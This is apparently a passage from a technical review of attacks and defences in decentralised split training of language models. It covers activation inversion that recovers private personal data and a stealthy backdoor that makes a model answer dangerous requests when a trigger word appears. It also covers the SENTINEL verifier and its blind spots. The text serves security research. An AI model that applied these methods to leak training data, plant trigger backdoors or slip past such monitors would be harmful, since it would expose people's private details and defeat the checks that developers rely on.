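The personal records are the most revealing test, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. This table shows how often the attack recovered a detail exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation:

| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
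| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Home address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Long random identifier | 17% | 4% | 10% |

A program generated these records at random, so the inversion model must have recovered the phone numbers from the activations rather than from the surrounding words. When the attack failed to recover a long string in full, it still usually got more than 80% of the characters right.

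Dai and colleagues also tried to extract the same details by prompting the finished models, but recovered at most 18% of the email addresses and 1% of the phone numbers. Prompting works only if the model has memorised a detail, whereas a middle stage receives each record's activations during training.

The inversion model has to share the client model's architecture. Dai and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every word with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. Against GPT2-XL, an inversion model of the same type had a perplexity of 1.7 to 4.2 on the private text, compared with 25 to 117 for one based on Mistral. Against the other two models, using the wrong architecture often resulted in a perplexity in the hundreds or thousands. Matching the architecture is only a minor obstacle, since the attacker can see the design of its own layers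 and download the original model.

The need for a public starting model is a more serious limit. If strangers train a model from scratch, the attacker has no ready-made copy of the early layers' weights and would have to obtain them some other way. Dai and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and did not test any defences.

An outsider could probably repeat this attack in full by eavesdropping on an unencrypted link between the second and third stages, which would carry the same activations. The eavesdropper would also need to identify the original model and the point where the link splits it. The project may announce the model, and the size of the activations would narrow the options. To find the split point, the eavesdropper could train one inversion model for each possible point and keep the one that produced readable text.

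### Why a Toronto study found little leakage

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li came to almost the opposite conclusion. They studied a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct the client's text. They used U-shaped split learning to keep the labels with the client, because a text generator's labels are the client's text shifted by one word. The server knows the public weights the client started from, but not how training changed them.

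Yao and Li adapted UnSplit, the attack that searches for the client's input and weights together. UnSplit improves its guess in small steps, but words can't be changed gradually, so their version searches for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It starts from the public weights instead of random ones, and at the end it replaces each embedding with the word whose embedding is closest.

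The table shows the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the server recovered from Wikipedia text when the client held only one transformer layer at the start of the model:

| Model | First training step | Second training step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 0.4% |
| OPT | 43.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 | 36.1% | 0.9% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.7% | 1.2% |

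The attack also failed on two other collections of text from the second step on, although it recovered 24% of the tokens when GPT-2 trained on emails. Yao and Li conclude that split learning can protect private text during fine-tuning. They suggest that clients use public text for the first step, or keep a few more layers.

Both studies used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Dai and colleagues achieved ROUGE-1 scores of 0.80 to 0.96 on it, while Yao and Li's attack scored 0.26 in the first step and 0.003 in the second. The texts and cut points differed, but the main difference is in what each attacker does with the public model:

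| | Dai and colleagues | Yao and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | third of six stages | server behind the client's first layers |
| Starting weights | public | public |
| Assumption about the changed weights | close enough to the originals to ignore | unknown, so the attack searches for them |
| Use of other text | trains an inversion model on Wikipedia | none |
| Method for each new message | one pass through the inversion model | a new search |

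Yao and Li excluded trained inversion models from their study, arguing that the attacker would need text similar to the client's and would then have no secret left to steal. Later results contradict this, because an inversion model trained on Wikipedia recovered random phone numbers.

The collapse after the first step also seems to come from the search, not from any real protection. Yao and Li's client trained with AdamW, whose first step changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate, 0.000005 when they trained the whole model. The client's weights were therefore almost the same in the second step as in the first, and an attacker who kept using the public weights should have done almost as well. An attack that also adjusts the weights can match the activations with the wrong text. In one test on Llama 2, the guessed text matched closely, but fewer than 1% of its tokens were correct.

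Yao and Li attribute much of the protection to dropout. When they turned it off, the attack recovered over 80% of GPT-2's tokens and over 50% of OPT's in the second step. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because it was also on in the first step, when the attack on GPT-2 succeeded. They didn't test Llama or Qwen with dropout off.

They say layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, plays a similar role because it depends on averages that only the client has. This explanation is doubtful because standard layer normalisation calculates those averages afresh from each input. The attack's second step also depended on sample length, recovering more than 80% of GPT-2's tokens from samples of up to 128 tokens but less than 1% from samples of 256.

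The study therefore shows only that one attack is unreliable, which doesn't make the activations safe to reveal. Training on public text first would do little against the activation inversion attack, which is designed for changing weights. Keeping a few more layers might not help much either, because if the six stages in the GPT2-XL test were equal, the attacker read activations that had passed through 16 layers.

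Stronger protection reduces accuracy or speed. Yao and Li cite an accuracy loss of 2% to 4% from differential privacy at ε = 0.67 with RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and a slowdown of at least 489 times from homomorphic encryption.

### A backdoor from one stage

A malicious stage can also change the model. Sabotage is easy, but anyone monitoring the model's performance can see the damage. In a 2024 attack by Lu and colleagues, for example, a malicious stage reversed the signs of activations and sent back noise.

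*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker holding a single middle stage can carry out an attack that is much harder to notice. The attacker aims to make the model answer dangerous requests, but only when the user includes a secret trigger word, and sees neither the prompts nor the model's answers.

Before the shared training starts, the attacker takes the public starting model, freezes every stage except its own, and trains that stage to produce the backdoor. It then subtracts the original weights from the new ones. During the shared training, it adds this difference to its stage in small portions while otherwise doing its work normally.

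Ersoy and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model. They divided it into four stages, gave the attacker the second and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. A separate safety model judged the answers:

| Training | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without an attack | about 20% |
| Fine-tuning with the backdoor, trigger present | 94% |
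| The same model after further safety training, trigger present | just over 60% |

The first figure shows that ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened the model's safety training, so the backdoor added about 74 percentage points. The model learned the finance task almost as well as it did without the attack, and its validation loss (the error on text held back from training) hardly changed.

Adding the change gradually was important because, when the attacker added all of it at the start, the validation loss jumped and later safety training removed the backdoor. The safety training didn't use the trigger word, since a defender wouldn't know it.

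The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and one position in the pipeline. Each stage also had a single owner. If several computers held copies of the same stage, the attacker would have to get its change into the other copies or make sure the final model included its own copy.

An attacker on the link couldn't repeat this attack as tested, because it changes weights inside a computer, and the activations and gradients sent over the link don't contain those weights. But the stages must deliver their weights when training ends. If they send them over an unencrypted link, an outsider who has prepared the same weight difference could add it then. The experiments don't cover this version, and later safety training might remove a change made all at once.

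### SENTINEL: checking every message between stages

SENTINEL places trusted computers, called *verifier nodes*, between the stages. Every message passes through a verifier, which compares it with what that stage normally sends. SENTINEL needs several workers at each stage, which hold the same layers but process different text.

The verifier keeps a running average m of a stage's activations:

m_t = βm_(t−1) + (1 − β) × (average of the workers' activations at step t).

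With β = 0.9, an old average of 2.0 and a new value of 2.2 give 1.8 + 0.22 = 2.02. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, usually with β = 0.8. It then checks each worker's message as follows:

1. It measures the distance between the message and the previous running average in four ways. These are the mean absolute difference, the distance after rescaling both to the same spread, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and the difference between the overall distributions of values.
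2. It compares each distance with recent normal ones, using their median and the gap between their lower and upper quartiles. It flags the worker if a distance lies more than k times this gap from the median. For example, with a median of 1.0, a gap of 0.2 and k = 1.5, it accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3.
3. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. A worker can clear a violation by behaving normally for 100 steps.
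4. It warns the other verifiers about the affected batch, so that they don't blame honest workers further along. On the way back, it replaces the affected gradients with the running average.

The system adjusts k during training to limit false alarms. It also needs a period with only honest workers, 1,000 steps in the main tests, to learn what normal messages look like.

#### What it detected

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested seven attacks, in which malicious workers sent constant values, random values, rescaled values, values with some signs reversed, values with added noise, values from earlier steps, or "invisible noise" modelled on *A Little Is Enough*. In the main test, 128 workers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model in 16 stages, and a quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious.

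The table shows detection F1 scores as percentages, and the final validation loss with and without SENTINEL. With no attack, the loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Activations: F1 | Loss with / without | Gradients: F1 | Loss with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100 | 3.81 / 11.76 | 100 | 3.83 / 3.94 |
| Random values | 100 | 3.83 / 7.78 | 100 | 3.82 / 9.60 |
| All signs reversed | 100 | 3.82 / 4.11 | 0 | 3.89 / 3.89 |
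| 10% of signs reversed | 100 | 3.82 / 4.62 | 0 | 3.98 / 3.99 |
| Values 100 steps old | 94 | 3.84 / 7.68 | 100 | 3.83 / 10.16 |
| Added noise | 88 | 3.83 / 3.89 | 100 | 3.83 / 10.81 |
| Invisible noise | 100 | 3.83 / 7.68 | 88 | 3.94 / 4.18 |

SENTINEL caught almost everything that would have ruined the model, but it missed reversed gradients completely, probably because gradients vary around zero. If the running average is 0, an honest gradient of 1 and a reversed one of −1 are equally far from it.

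Undetected attacks raised the model's loss from 3.82 to 3.98, which makes its perplexity about 17% higher. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this effect as negligible, but that understates it.

Detection also weakened in some larger tests. Against a mixture of activation attacks on a 4-billion-parameter model with 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 68.6% of the malicious workers and had an F1 score of 79.6%, although the paper's introduction describes its scores as consistently above 90%. The final loss was 3.71, still close to the normal 3.67. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL missed the added-noise attacks entirely. It caught every worker that sent old activations, but nearly two-thirds of the workers it flagged were honest.

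SENTINEL did better against attackers who knew how it worked, catching all of them. These attackers calculated the running average themselves and gradually shifted their messages away from it.

#### How much the guarantees cover

The paper proves that if fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious, training still converges to a region near a stationary point, where the loss has almost stopped changing. The size of the region depends on the detection threshold τ.

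The proof shows that a small enough change will go undetected, then wrongly assumes that any undetected change must be small. The reversed gradient is a counterexample, because it goes undetected although it differs from the honest gradient by 2. A weaker limit does hold for a simple distance, since two values within τ of the same average can't be more than 2τ apart. But when the average is near zero, this limit still allows a complete reversal.

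A second result concerns how many malicious workers the system can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. With p stages of d workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious workers is no more than

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages of 100 workers and ε = 0.05, the formula allows 528 malicious workers out of 1,600. For 16 stages of eight, as in the main test, it gives −13, which means it gives no guarantee. At that size, if each worker had a 25% chance of being malicious, at least one of the 16 stages would lack an honest majority about 86% of the time. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of malicious workers at each attacked stage.

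Neither result rules out a backdoor. The finance experiment showed that a model can reach a low loss and still contain one. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave backdoors and privacy attacks outside their scope. Gensyn, the company where two of the backdoor researchers work, warns in *Backdoor in the Middle* that verification based on learned patterns "may not provide any security". The two papers don't test SENTINEL against this backdoor. SENTINEL might have difficulty detecting it, because the attacker's stage changes slowly and the running average would change with it.

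#### What trusting the verifiers costs

Verifiers need little computing power. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that one would cost $0.154 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.212 for a worker with a graphics processor. Having a second worker repeat every calculation instead would catch all the attacks but halve the training speed. They give speeds of 12,966 tokens per second for SENTINEL and 6,483 for duplicated work. The first figure is exactly twice the second, so it seems to have been calculated without allowing for any delay from the checks.

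How much network traffic SENTINEL adds depends on the system. In SWARM, a method for training over the internet, computers called trainer nodes already carry messages between stages, and SENTINEL adds its checks to these nodes. In a pipeline whose stages contact each other directly, SENTINEL would require every message to make two trips instead of one. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran the SWARM version with 128 workers and 32 trainer nodes on Amazon's cloud, and training continued normally despite the attacks.

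A bigger drawback is that workers must trust the verifiers. Verifiers decrypt every message, so the operator has in effect installed a man in the middle on every link. A dishonest or hacked verifier could run the activation inversion attack on any stage's output, including that of the earliest layers, where inversion works best. It could also forge activations and gradients, and no other part of the system checks it. Workers couldn't easily detect forgeries by signing their messages to each other, because SENTINEL itself replaces some gradients.

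How much this matters depends on who runs the verifiers. SWARM's trainer nodes already handle the training text, so letting them read activations reveals little more. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect a central coordinator to control the verifiers, and assume that honest workers hold the first layer and the last two. Strangers can then contribute most of the computing power, but they still have to rely on one trusted organisation. If volunteers ran the verifiers, the system would need a way to check those volunteers too.

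SENTINEL also doesn't remove the need for link encryption. An outsider on an unencrypted link could carry out all seven kinds of sabotage, since each requires only the messages on that link or recordings of earlier ones. The verifier would attribute the altered messages to the honest worker that sent them and ban it after five violations. If the outsider altered messages after the verifier checked them, the next worker would compute from false data and might be flagged instead. Authenticated encryption between each worker and its verifier would prevent both kinds of tampering.
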